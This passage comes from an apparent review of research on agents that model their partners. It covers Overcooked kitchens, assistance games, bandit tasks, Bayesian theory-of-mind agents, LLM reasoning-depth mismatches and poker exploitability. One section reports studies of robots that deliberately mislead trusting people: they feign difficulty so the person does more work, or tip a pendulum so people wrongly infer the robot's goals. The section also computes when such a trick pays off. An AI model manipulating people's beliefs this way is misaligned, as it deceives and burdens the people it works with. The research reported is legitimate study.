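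One likely reason the learner succeeded is that its practice partner still acted randomly. In the example above, the training clone would have stepped aside about half the time, so the learner would have had to learn to handle both cases. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, its training covered many of the situations it later met. In four of the five kitchens, the learner also began with self-play and moved gradually to the clone. Carroll and colleagues had found that agents trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

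The planner was tested with a deterministic partner and in shorter games than the learner, so the comparison doesn't show that learning is safer than planning in general. A planner that kept the clone's probabilities might have avoided most of the loops, but Carroll and colleagues thought this would take too much computation.

They also discuss a rival explanation for the learner's success. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the learner may have done well because it got used to a wider range of situations, rather than because the clone resembled people. They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Training in a population should also make an agent more robust, but the population agent had the same problems as the self-play agent. Planners can compute a plan from any situation, yet they showed the same broad trend.

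Neither reason is conclusive. A population of three similar agents offers little variety, and *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents from both kinds of training overfit to their training partners. The planners benefited from a human model only when it was exact, so the only evidence that an imperfect model helps comes from the learner. Carroll and colleagues did not train a learner with a partner that was as erratic as the human model but unlike a person, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from knowing about people.

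### Sixty people in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three agents: the learner that had practiced with the clone, the self-play agent or the population agent. Each person played in all five kitchens. The learner did better than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference between agents was significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In some cases, people scored significantly higher with the learner than pairs of people had scored together.

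The statistical evidence is a little weaker than it appears from these figures. The researchers excluded 41 games from the main analysis. Some were incomplete, and in many others the person made no attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. With the uncooperative games included, the learner's advantage over the population agent was still significant, but its advantage over the self-play agent was not quite (p = .06). The researchers report p < .01 for the overall difference in this second analysis, although F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to about .018. Both analyses also appear to count each game as a separate observation, but games by the same person are probably alike, so the true p-values may be higher.

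The recorded games show how the agents' assumptions affected their play. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only one of the two pots, and would wait for the person to deliver a soup from that pot while the person was filling the other one. The learner that had practiced with the clone used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually played as if everyone would go around in one particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained learner kept to the shorter route when carrying a dish to collect soup, but usually adapted to the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

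The clones predicted the 60 people's actions decently, but the self-play and population agents predicted them poorly and were often confidently wrong. These agents gave some of the people's actual moves a probability so close to zero that the researchers raised it to 0.1% to keep the calculation from failing.

The human model helped less with people than with the test clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was in the way. People could learn to keep clear, but the test clone could not learn during a game. This adaptation would mainly help the agents with the worst assumptions, because the agent that used the human model gave people less to work around. Tests with simulated partners that never adapt may therefore exaggerate how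 much a wrong partner model hurts performance.

The clone's quality also varied. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, a pair of clones scored well below the average pair of people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the learner did worse in these layouts because its expectations of people were still wrong.

### Eight simulated builders

The clones in the Overcooked experiments replaced the assumption that the partner is a coordinating expert. Laidlaw and colleagues' 2025 building game allows a comparison with a different near-optimal partner, one who noisily pursues a goal. It is an assistance game, so the assistant must also infer which house the person wants.

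Laidlaw and colleagues made eight models of the person. Two learned to build by maximizing reward. One used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, with a bonus for random behavior. The other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with search. Three were clones, one fitted to recordings of people building alone, one to recordings of people building with a human assistant, and one to both. The last three were hybrids that used a method called piKL to combine each clone with a planner.

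A setting controls how closely the hybrid follows the clone. At the closest setting, the hybrid predicted people's actions best, with a cross-entropy of 1.91, but built more slowly than they did. With more planning, it built faster than they did, and its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a setting in between, with a cross-entropy of 1.98, because the hybrid then built at almost the same pace as people.

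Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The table gives some of their results, showing how many blocks the simulated person had to place or break with each assistant. The first results column is for tests with the clone fitted to all the recordings, and the second is for tests with the matching hybrid, which resembled people more closely overall.

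| Model that the assistant trained with | Model's cross-entropy with real play | Actions by the clone | Actions by the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 200 | 250 |
| PPO builder | 12.23 | 191 | 230 |
| AlphaZero builder | 6.85 | 192 | 215 |
| Clone, people alone | 2.11 | 164 | 208 |
| Clone, people with an assistant | 2.13 | 163 | 204 |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 166 | 204 |
| Hybrid, people alone | 2.18 | 171 | 192 |
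| Hybrid, people with an assistant | 2.25 | 166 | 187 |
| Hybrid, all recordings | 1.98 | 159 | 183 |

The hybrid and its assistant finished 90% to 94% of the house whichever assistant it was, so fewer actions did mean more help. With the clone, the assistants differed more than the action counts suggest. The clone finished 71% of the house alone, 70% or 71% with the assistants trained with reward-maximizing builders, and 75% to 80% with the others.

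The assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing builders helped least. The PPO builder gave people's actual actions a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000, compared with about 1 in 7 for the hybrid, if the cross-entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual. The assistant trained with the PPO builder saved the hybrid 20 actions out of 250, while the one trained with the hybrid saved it 67. In this test, a very wrong partner model therefore removed most of the benefit of assistance, but the assistant was still better than none.

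A model that predicts better is not always a better training partner. Of the eight models, the clone fitted to all the recordings had the lowest cross-entropy, but the assistant trained with it saved only 46 actions when tested with the hybrid. The assistant trained with the hybrid fitted to people building alone saved 58, although that model was a worse predictor and also differed from the test partner. The clones' slow building may explain this, since it leads an assistant to overestimate how much help its user needs. The smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance, because each test covered only 100 games. Laidlaw and colleagues report margins of error of about 3 actions for averages over 1,000 games, which suggests margins of about 10 here.

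The mismatch can also cause harm in the opposite direction. As a test partner, the PPO builder took 389 actions alone and between 507 and 537 with the assistants trained with clones. Even with the assistant trained with the PPO builder itself, it took 401. The fitted models made better training partners because the other test partners resembled people, and they would not necessarily be better for training an assistant to help a very different kind of user.

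### A good partner model and an assistant that can use it

An accurate partner model is of little use if the agent can't work out a good response to it. Laidlaw and colleagues first used PPO, the method that had worked in Overcooked, to train an assistant with a clone as its partner. They tested it with the same clone, so there was no mismatch, yet the assistant contributed 0% of the house. After they changed the reward and the training procedure, the best version contributed only 7%.

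They suspected that the assistant was getting too little useful feedback to learn both what the person wanted and how to help. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next action separately, then uses both predictions to search for good moves. With the same clone as partner, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the clone's actions from 200 to 158.

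Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the hybrid-trained assistant on 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then four times in random order: alone, with this assistant, with an imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human player. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the helpfulness of the hybrid-trained assistant at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the hybrid-trained assistant than when building alone. Several were impressed that the assistant removed similar misplaced blocks after they had removed one or two themselves.

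This study shows that an assistant trained with a fitted model can help real people, but not that the fitted model was a better training partner than a near-optimal one, because nobody built with an assistant that had trained with the PPO or AlphaZero builder. The imitation-trained assistant doesn't provide that comparison either, because it learned to copy a human assistant instead of planning around a model of the user. The evidence that reward-maximizing models make worse training partners comes only from the simulations.

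### Helping people who are still learning

In both games, the person knew the goal from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the 2019 study of people who are still learning what they like, includes a larger test of wrong models. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person requests one of four options, but the robot decides which one they get. Each option gives 1 point with some unknown probability. The robot sees the requests but not the rewards.

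The person could learn in five ways. A greedy learner requests the option with the best average so far but picks at random one time in ten. A win-stay learner repeats an option that has just given a reward and otherwise switches. A Thompson sampling learner requests each option as often as it seems likely to be the best. An optimistic learner favors options that could still turn out to be very good, and a Gittins learner follows the optimal strategy for a version of the task that never ends. A sixth kind of person, the noisily optimal one, knows the best option from the start but picks at random one time in ten.

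The study trained a separate robot to help each of the six kinds of person, then tested every robot with all six kinds. The table shows how many points the person gained or lost compared with having no robot.

| Real person | Robot assumes greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | Optimistic | Gittins | Noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
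| Win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

The robot that assumed a noisily optimal person made four of the five kinds of learner worse off, partly because someone who is learning has to request options that may not be the best. A robot that assumes the person already knows which option is best treats these requests as mistakes and overrides them. Suppose one option is known to earn a point half the time, and a new one actually earns a point 80% of the time but fails on its first try. A greedy learner will usually go back to the familiar option, and a robot that provides whatever the learner has requested most often will then keep providing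 it, even if the learner later asks for the new one. The learner loses 0.3 points a round on average and never finds out that the new option is better.

In 20 of the table's pairings, the person is learning and the robot has the wrong model of how they learn. The person did better than with the robot that assumed noisy optimality in 16 of these pairings, but better than with no robot in only nine. Compared with having no robot, the person lost an average of about 0.2 points with the robot that had the wrong model of learning, and about 1.3 with the one that assumed noisy optimality.

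The effect of a wrong model depended heavily on which wrong model the robot had. The robot trained for a greedy learner helped every learner except the Gittins learner, who already chose so well that even the robot trained for them made things slightly worse. The robot trained for the Gittins learner harmed every learner except the optimistic one, although the study describes it as harming all of them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* does not explain why some models transfer so much better than others, and it tested no real people, so a designer can't assume that a robot trained for a greedy learner would be equally safe with them.

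### Which near-optimal partner does badly

The Overcooked results are evidence against assuming that the partner is a coordinating expert who shares the agent's own conventions, because the self-play agent did badly with people. The evidence for fitted models is weaker. The other learner may have succeeded for reasons other than its fitted model, and the results for the planner with the training clone show that replacing the expert with a fitted model can make performance worse. None of the agents assumed a Boltzmann-rational person, so the results provide little evidence about models in which people pursue a goal noisily.

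The building game provides evidence against one version of the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the builder rarely makes mistakes. The PPO builder's bonus for random behavior had a weight of 0.03, which in the ideal case corresponds to a β of about 33. At that β, the builder would choose an action worth 0.1 points less than the best one only about 4% as often as the best one. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that their results show the problem with modeling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational, but they report only one setting for the PPO builder.

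A lower β might not have been enough, because the game has more than 20,000 possible actions, most of them useless at any given moment. If the builder made more mistakes and spread them evenly over all valid actions, it would soon stop building anything recognizable. The hybrid avoids this by making its mistakes where people make theirs. If its penalty for departing from the clone is the KL divergence between the two, the best balance between reward and human habits is

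$$P(a)\propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* and the first factor is the clone's probability of taking it. (The search that Laidlaw and colleagues used approximates a closely related rule.) This is the Boltzmann formula with each action weighted by how often people take it. The training partners that produced the best assistants in the building game were therefore themselves noisy pursuers of a goal, with habits fitted to people.

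*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reaches a similar compromise with much less human data. The usual Boltzmann-rational model assumes that a person makes an independent random choice at every step, so one mistake doesn't help predict the next. This method instead starts with a probability distribution over whole policies and uses the person's actions during a single game to infer which one they are following. If someone keeps taking the long way around, the agent can learn to expect it. The method predicted people and collaborated with them as well as models based on imitation learning. An agent can therefore start by assuming that its partner is near-optimal and still do well, provided it revises that assumption as it watches them.

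In the bandit task, modeling the person as noisily optimal failed for a different reason. The robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew which options were best. No value of β would correct this error, because a learner's early requests depend on which options happened to give rewards rather than on which are best.

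## Theory-of-mind agents that misjudge how their partner reasons

Each robot in the bandit task assumed that its partner learned in one particular way and never revised that assumption. A Bayesian theory-of-mind agent considers several accounts of how its partner thinks and gives more weight to those that best predict the partner's actions. A wrong assumption should then do less damage, because evidence can overturn it. But the agent can only choose among the accounts on its list, and the true one may be missing.

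### Hypotheses, updates and responses

The agent's hypotheses can be about the partner's goal, the partner's beliefs about the world, or how deeply the partner reasons about the agent. Each must give a probability for every action the partner might take. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) calls such a hypothesis a type and treats it as a black box that takes in the interaction history and returns action probabilities.

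Suppose a robot and a person are making a salad, and the person is about to chop either the tomato or the lettuce. The robot initially considers both equally likely. It expects someone who wants the tomato to step left 70% of the time, and someone who wants the lettuce to do so 20% of the time. After the person takes one step to the left, the robot's estimate of the chance that they want the tomato rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. After a second step to the left, it rises to about 92%.

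The robot then weighs its options by these probabilities. If it goes for the lettuce, it earns 10 points when the person is chopping the tomato and nothing when they both reach for the same thing. Fetching a plate earns 6 points either way. At even odds the lettuce is worth 5 points on average, so the robot starts toward the plates. After the person's first step the lettuce is worth 7.8, and the robot changes course. In general, the agent's belief in type θ after history *h*, and the action it then picks, are

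$$P(\theta\mid h_t)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{k<t}\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h_t)\,Q_\theta(h_t,a)$$

where π with subscript θ gives the type's action probabilities and *Q* is the value of an action with a partner of that type. (The full method also takes into account what the agent will learn from the partner's later moves.)

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as you like if the partner has one fixed type, that type is among those the agent considers, and the agent gives each of them some probability at the start. In simulations of 78 simple two-player games, the agent considered ten types, including the true one, and often identified it within three to five rounds. But different starting probabilities still led to different payoffs long afterward, because the agent's first moves had already changed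 how its partner played.

### When no hypothesis is true

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so one that predicts badly still ends up with nearly all the probability if the others predict worse. An agent's confidence that its partner is of a given type is therefore no evidence that the type is right.

Whether misjudging the partner hurts the agent depends on the task. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent succeeds as soon as it makes the same choice as the partner in the same round. The agent has two hypotheses, that the partner always goes right and that the partner repeats the sequence left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict that the partner will go right in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then at the latest.

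If the agent instead has a single hypothesis, that the partner goes right, left, right, left, it is wrong in every round. The agent always makes the opposite choice from its partner and never succeeds, although it expects to succeed each time. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of hypotheses critical if it can keep the agent failing like this. To prevent it, they propose adding to the set a model that learns from the partner's actions. Any standard learning method would soon learn the alternating pattern, and the agent's belief would shift toward that model.

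A partner who changes type causes a different problem. Suppose the partner switches at random between always playing A and always playing B, but the agent assumes the partner is permanently one of these types. Once the agent has seen both actions, each action has ruled out one type, so both types have probability zero and the calculation fails. Adding the probabilities that each type gives to the observed actions, instead of multiplying them, avoids this. But if the partner always plays A and the alternative type plays A half the time, the correct type's probability settles at two-thirds with adding, while with multiplying it approaches certainty, as it should.

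An agent can also test whether a hypothesis about its partner is credible. In a test by Albrecht and colleagues, the agent generates actions that the hypothesized partner might have taken, compares them with the actual ones, and rejects the hypothesis if the difference is too large to be due to chance. It can then try other hypotheses or fall back on a safe strategy. The best versions of this test were almost always correct when partners ignored the agent and acted at random. When partners adapted to the agent, the test often failed to reject wrong hypotheses, because the agent never acted in ways that would reveal the differences. The self-driving car that never tried to merge had the same problem, since it never saw the driver yield. The test did better when the agent acted at random and so saw more of its partner's responses.

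### Inferring who is doing what in a kitchen

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built a Bayesian agent for cooking tasks like those in Overcooked. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, has a hypothesis for each way of dividing the available jobs, including both cooks working on the same one. Under each hypothesis, the partner pursues their assigned job Boltzmann-rationally. The agent initially favors jobs that the cooks can finish quickly, updates its beliefs after every step, and plans for the most probable division of work instead of averaging over all possible divisions.

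Two copies of this agent finished a recipe in 35.3 steps on average. A version that started with the same beliefs but never updated them took 37.6, and a version that updated its beliefs but started with equal probabilities took 50.4. So with two cooks, most of the benefit came from sensible starting beliefs. Updating helped more with three cooks, reducing the average from 41.3 steps to 34.5.

The agent also worked with partners whose reasoning it had not anticipated. A greedy cook always does the job it can finish soonest, whatever the others are doing. Two greedy cooks took 71.1 steps, partly because they could not plan to pass things across a counter. A greedy cook paired with the Bayesian agent took 58.9 steps, and one paired with the version that never updated took 63.3. Averaged over all partners other than copies of itself, the Bayesian agent took 48.2 steps and the version that never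 updated took 50.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bayesian Delegation may tolerate such partners because it only has to infer what they are doing, not why. A greedy cook walking toward the tomato looks much like a thoughtful one. The agent also resets its beliefs whenever someone finishes a job or a new one becomes possible, so a wrong inference can't last long. Wang and colleagues didn't pair the agent with people, but they asked 45 people to watch scenes of two cooks and judge what each was doing. The agent's beliefs matched these judgments better than those of the four alternatives tested.

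Even a correct belief about a partner doesn't help if the agent acts on it too late. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on language models often continued a job after correctly inferring that their partner had taken it over. The paper's agent stops and replans when its partner does something improbable under its current estimate of the partner. It checks for this before updating the estimate, because the new estimate might make the action seem probable. Simpler rules for when to replan could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times a game, far more often than this agent did.

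### One level too deep

The partner's depth of reasoning is harder to infer from a few steps than the partner's current job. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested language-model agents that reasoned to a fixed depth. A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. A depth-1 agent assumes a depth-0 partner, predicts what that partner will do and responds to it. A depth-2 agent assumes a depth-1 partner. The same kind of recursion separates the pragmatic robot from the literal one.

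In Mu and colleagues' simplest game, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. A game has 15 rounds, so an agent can earn at most 75 points. In the version with a one-step memory, each agent sees only what its partner chose in the last round. Every game starts from a state in which the agents have failed to coordinate.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A depth-0 agent picks what would have worked against its partner's last choice, so it switches to B. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Each extra level of reasoning reverses the action. If both agents switch or both stay, their choices match and they fail again. If one switches and the other stays, they choose differently and succeed, and the same reasoning leads them to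 repeat those choices for the rest of the game.

Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times in this game and in four other tasks. The first is a variant of the game in which agents know how often their partner has chosen each option. The next two are navigation tasks in which the agents must reach their own goals on a small grid without blocking each other. In the second navigation task, one agent has to step aside. The last task is a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. The table averages over which agent takes which role. A failed run counts as 30 steps in navigation and 100 in Overcooked.

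| Depths of the two agents | Points, one-step memory | Points, longer memory | Steps, first navigation task | Steps, second navigation task | Steps, Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97 |

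Mu and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate best when their depths are adjacent, so that one of them is right about the other. But in this game, only a one-level error about the partner's depth reverses the prediction. A two-level error does no harm, because depth-0 and depth-2 partners make the same choice. When depths 1 and 2 are paired, for example, the depth-1 agent wrongly believes that its partner is at depth 0 and still gets a perfect score. By the same logic, a depth-3 agent would score 75 with a depth-0 partner, although neither would be right about the other.

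### Why the game punishes errors so heavily

In the game with one-step memory, only one of the two options works against any given choice, so a wrong prediction always leads to the wrong response. The agents also learned nothing from failing, because failure put them back in the situation they started from. Mu and colleagues had set the language model to produce very little random variation, so the agents were nearly deterministic. A little randomness would have helped, as with the planner and the clone that blocked each other in Overcooked. An agent that tossed a coin every round would average 37.5 points with any partner.

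Assuming a coordinating expert doesn't solve the problem either. As with two people meeting in a doorway, there are two equally good joint plans.

Mu and colleagues also tried a version with three options, so that two would work whatever the partner chose, and let the language model vary its answers more. Random choices would earn 50 points. Pairs with the same depth, or with depths 0 and 2, now averaged 40.5 to 66.0 with one-step memory, while pairs with adjacent depths averaged 46.5 to 74.0. Depths 1 and 2 scored 46.5 in one assignment of roles and 61.0 in the other, less than depths 0 and 2 scored in either. Because both changed at once, the result doesn't show whether the third option or the extra randomness did more to protect mismatched pairs.

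The navigation and Overcooked results show that the problem also occurs outside abstract games. But these tasks were symmetrical, and the agents had few ways around each other. If one cook were closer to the pot, both might agree on who should go first, regardless of how deeply they reasoned. All the agents also ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. A stronger model would not necessarily do better, because an agent that reasons more reliably at the wrong depth will make the wrong choice more often.

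Language models can misjudge both how deeply a partner reasons and what it knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested whether models could settle on the same choice as a partner. They did best when both sides had the same knowledge. When their knowledge differed, both made the intended choice only about 20% to 30% of the time.

### Estimating the partner's depth

Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that estimates its partner's reasoning depth during the task. It simulates a partner at each of the three depths and counts how often each simulation mispredicts the real partner's actions. One version, follow-the-leader, always uses the depth with the fewest errors. The other, Hedge, gives each depth a weight, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 after each wrong prediction, and picks a depth at random with probability proportional to its weight.

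When the partner's depth was fixed, follow-the-leader scored 75 in the one-step-memory game with a partner at depth 0 or 2, and 70 with a partner at depth 1. It lost only one round, because its first guess was wrong. In Overcooked it took 44 to 52 steps, about as long as the well-matched pairs. Hedge did almost as well, scoring 70 to 73 in the one-step-memory game.

Two copies of the follow-the-leader agent scored 0. Suppose both have just chosen A and each guesses that the other is at depth 0. Both expect a switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other is at depth 1 and will stay again, so both switch. All three depths have now been wrong once, and if the agents break ties by returning to depth 0, the cycle starts over. Each agent correctly tracks what the other just did, but both update their guesses in the same way at the same time. Two Hedge agents averaged 68, because their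 random choices soon made them differ.

The advantage over agents that don't estimate depth was smaller with a wider range of partners. Across pairings with other types of agent in Overcooked, follow-the-leader averaged 48.1 steps and Hedge 49.2. An agent trained by reinforcement learning in a population, with no explicit model of its partner's reasoning, averaged 49.1. Mu and colleagues didn't test any of these agents with people.

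Identical agents can also share errors without any recursive reasoning. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had language models infer facts about their teammates, such as which conventions they followed. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong about 32% of the teammates it had evidence about, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 11%. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all misread the same teammate 16% of the time, and three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 did so 9% of the time, compared with about 3.4% and 0.15% if the copies' errors had been independent.

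Whether shared errors hurt or help a team depends on how it uses its beliefs. If two beliefs are each right 80% of the time and a job fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% of the time when they always coincide. If the job fails when either belief is wrong, the failure rates are 36% and 20%, so shared errors help. In the card game Hanabi, where one player can often make up for another's misreading, shared errors usually made acting on the beliefs less useful. Some models passed an accuracy test but left the team worse off than if it had ignored their inferences.

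### Wrong theories and good driving plans

The driving study by Swamy and colleagues is the main evidence that a theory-of-mind agent can do well even when it is wrong about how its partner reasons. Its theory-of-mind model was close to an assumption that the driver acts near-optimally, because only the weights on the driver's goals were fitted, while the neural network learned everything from data.

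The theory-of-mind model had an advantage even before it was trained on any interaction between the two cars. Swamy and colleagues first trained both models on recordings of a person driving alone. The two made very similar predictions, but the theory-of-mind model assumed that drivers want to avoid collisions, so it could predict that a driver would make room for a merging car. The network's training data contained no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so it predicted no reaction.

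Swamy and colleagues then made eight changes to the simulated driver. The altered drivers included some with blind spots or a shorter planning horizon, an aggressive one, one who swerved away if the robot turned slightly toward their lane, and one who panicked and stopped when another car came close. The theory-of-mind planner did better than the network with every altered driver when there was little data. With enough data, the network matched the planner on most of them but never beat it.

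In another test, they trained both models on the original driver and used them with the altered ones without further training. The theory-of-mind planner generally transferred better. The drivers who panicked, planned one step ahead or had weaker control of the car all drove more slowly, which made it easier to merge in front of them. The planner did even better with them than with the driver it had trained on. The network's predictions got worse because these drivers put it in situations unlike its training data. Both methods performed as well as they had with the original driver when paired with the driver who swerved away and with one who disliked having cars in their blind spot.

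The wrong theories did little harm because most of them led to the same plan. Merging in front of a driver can still be the best move even if that driver misjudges distances, fails to plan far enough ahead or panics. The planner was also lucky with the aggressive driver, because its wrong prediction made up for its short planning horizon. In the game with two options, by contrast, every wrong prediction reversed the best choice. Swamy and colleagues expect that, in general, a network with enough of the right data would eventually perform better. Their results support using a theory of mind most strongly when data are scarce and the likely errors don't change what the agent should do.

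### A robot that relies on a person's trust

A theory-of-mind agent takes a bigger risk when its plan depends on changing what its partner thinks. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies people who try to infer a robot's goal from its actions. A trusting person doesn't consider that the robot may be acting to influence them, so a robot that knows this can mislead them.

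In one example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. The robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries in a round, and the person loses 0.25 times the square of the number they carry. If the person knows the robot's goal and both play a Nash equilibrium, the robot brings two plates each round. It earns 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, and the person earns 4.

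With a trusting person, the robot brings one plate and then stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot now earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the person earns 3 − 1 = 2. This isn't a common-payoff game, because the two players want different things, and the robot gains 0.4 while the person loses 2.

Suppose instead that the person learns nothing from the single plate and keeps waiting for the robot. Then only one plate reaches the table and the robot earns 0.8, which is 1.6 less than the equilibrium strategy would have earned. The robot should try the trick only if it is more than 80% sure that the person will respond as expected. This is an instance of a rule that Beaumaster and Schrater use to judge when acting on a belief about a partner is worthwhile. If being right gains *g* and being wrong loses *l*, the break-even accuracy is

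$$\frac{l}{g+l}=\frac{1.6}{0.4+1.6}=80\%$$

In the salad example, the robot that left the plates for the lettuce could gain 4 or lose 6, so it needed to be only 60% sure to break even.

Losey and Sadigh measured the effect of such errors in a simulation where a robot and a person push a table toward a goal. The robot that modeled trust began by pulling the table the wrong way. This convinced the simulated person that the robot cared mostly about saving effort, so the person took over. When the person learned as the robot assumed, this robot had lower costs than two alternatives at every learning rate tested, and the person's costs fell too. One alternative followed the equilibrium strategy, which treats the person as an expert who already knows the robot's goal and acts accordingly. The other optimistically assumed that it could make the person believe it had any goal it chose.

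The ranking could change when the simulated person didn't learn this way. Some simulated people never revised their first impression of the robot, and others expected it to repeat its latest push for a while. With them, the robot that modeled trust could do worse than both alternatives, because pulling the table away from the goal took effort and taught the person nothing. It lost less when it assumed people learn quickly, because it then pulled the table back less. Losey and Sadigh recommend starting from that assumption when the robot is unsure how someone learns.

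They also had ten people balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes tipped it over to get them more involved. People did contribute more than they did with a robot that always helped, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. People also tended to believe, wrongly, that the robot didn't want to keep it upright. The robot's rewards included the person's involvement, so tipping the pendulum may still have increased its total reward, but the robot without a model of trust was the better partner for someone who only wanted a balanced pendulum.

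## Poker and security games: exploiting an opponent or playing safe

In most of the cooperative tasks so far, no strategy guaranteed a decent score with every partner, so the harm from a wrong model depended on the default it replaced. Two-player zero-sum games have a natural default, a Nash equilibrium strategy. It is also a minimax strategy, so on average it earns at least a fixed amount, the value of the game, against any opponent. A designer who doesn't trust a model of the opponent can use this strategy instead.

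A strategy's exploitability is how far its earnings fall below the game's value when it faces the opponent that punishes it most. In small games, a computer can calculate this almost exactly. *StratFormer* (2026), for example, computes an equilibrium for a test game with 936 decision situations and stops when the equilibrium's exploitability is below one millionth. Researchers can therefore measure, in the same units, what a model of the opponent gains when it is right and what it could lose when it is wrong.

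Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Choosing each option with probability one third averages 0 against every opponent, so its exploitability is 0. Now suppose the agent models its opponent as playing rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.25 a round if the model is right. If the opponent favors scissors to the same degree instead, the agent loses an average of 0.25 a round. Against someone who always plays scissors, it loses 1 a round, so the exploitability of always playing paper is 1.

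Exploiting an opponent isn't always risky. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives an example from tic-tac-toe in which the opponent replies badly to an opening move in the corner. Opening in the corner or in the middle leads to a draw against a perfect player, so the agent loses nothing by choosing the corner if its model is wrong. In another example, the opponent blunders only after a move that a perfect player would punish with a win. The agent should make that move only if it is more than 50% sure of its model.

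### Seven programs and a best response to each

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured the risk of trusting a model in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It reports winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

The full game has almost 10^18 states, so they treated similar hands as identical to get a simplified game with about 6.5 billion. To model a program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands against an opponent that called or raised at random. They counted how often the program took each action in each situation of the simplified game, then computed the best response to those frequencies. They did this for seven programs and played each response against all seven and against an eighth, CFR5, which approximates an equilibrium of the same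 simplified game.

| Program | Equilibrium player's winnings from it | Winnings of the best response to it | That response's worst result with another program | That response's average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | −129 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −97 | −14 |
| A60 | 93 | 2170 | −701 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 1048 | −557 | −148 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −89 | 3 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 | −11 |
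| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −50 | 2 |

The best response to the poker program A60 won 2170 a hand from A60 but lost an average of 472 to the other seven programs. Although A60 was weak, it beat all six responses to other programs. The equilibrium player did not lose to any program and won an average of 56, but it won only 93 from A60.

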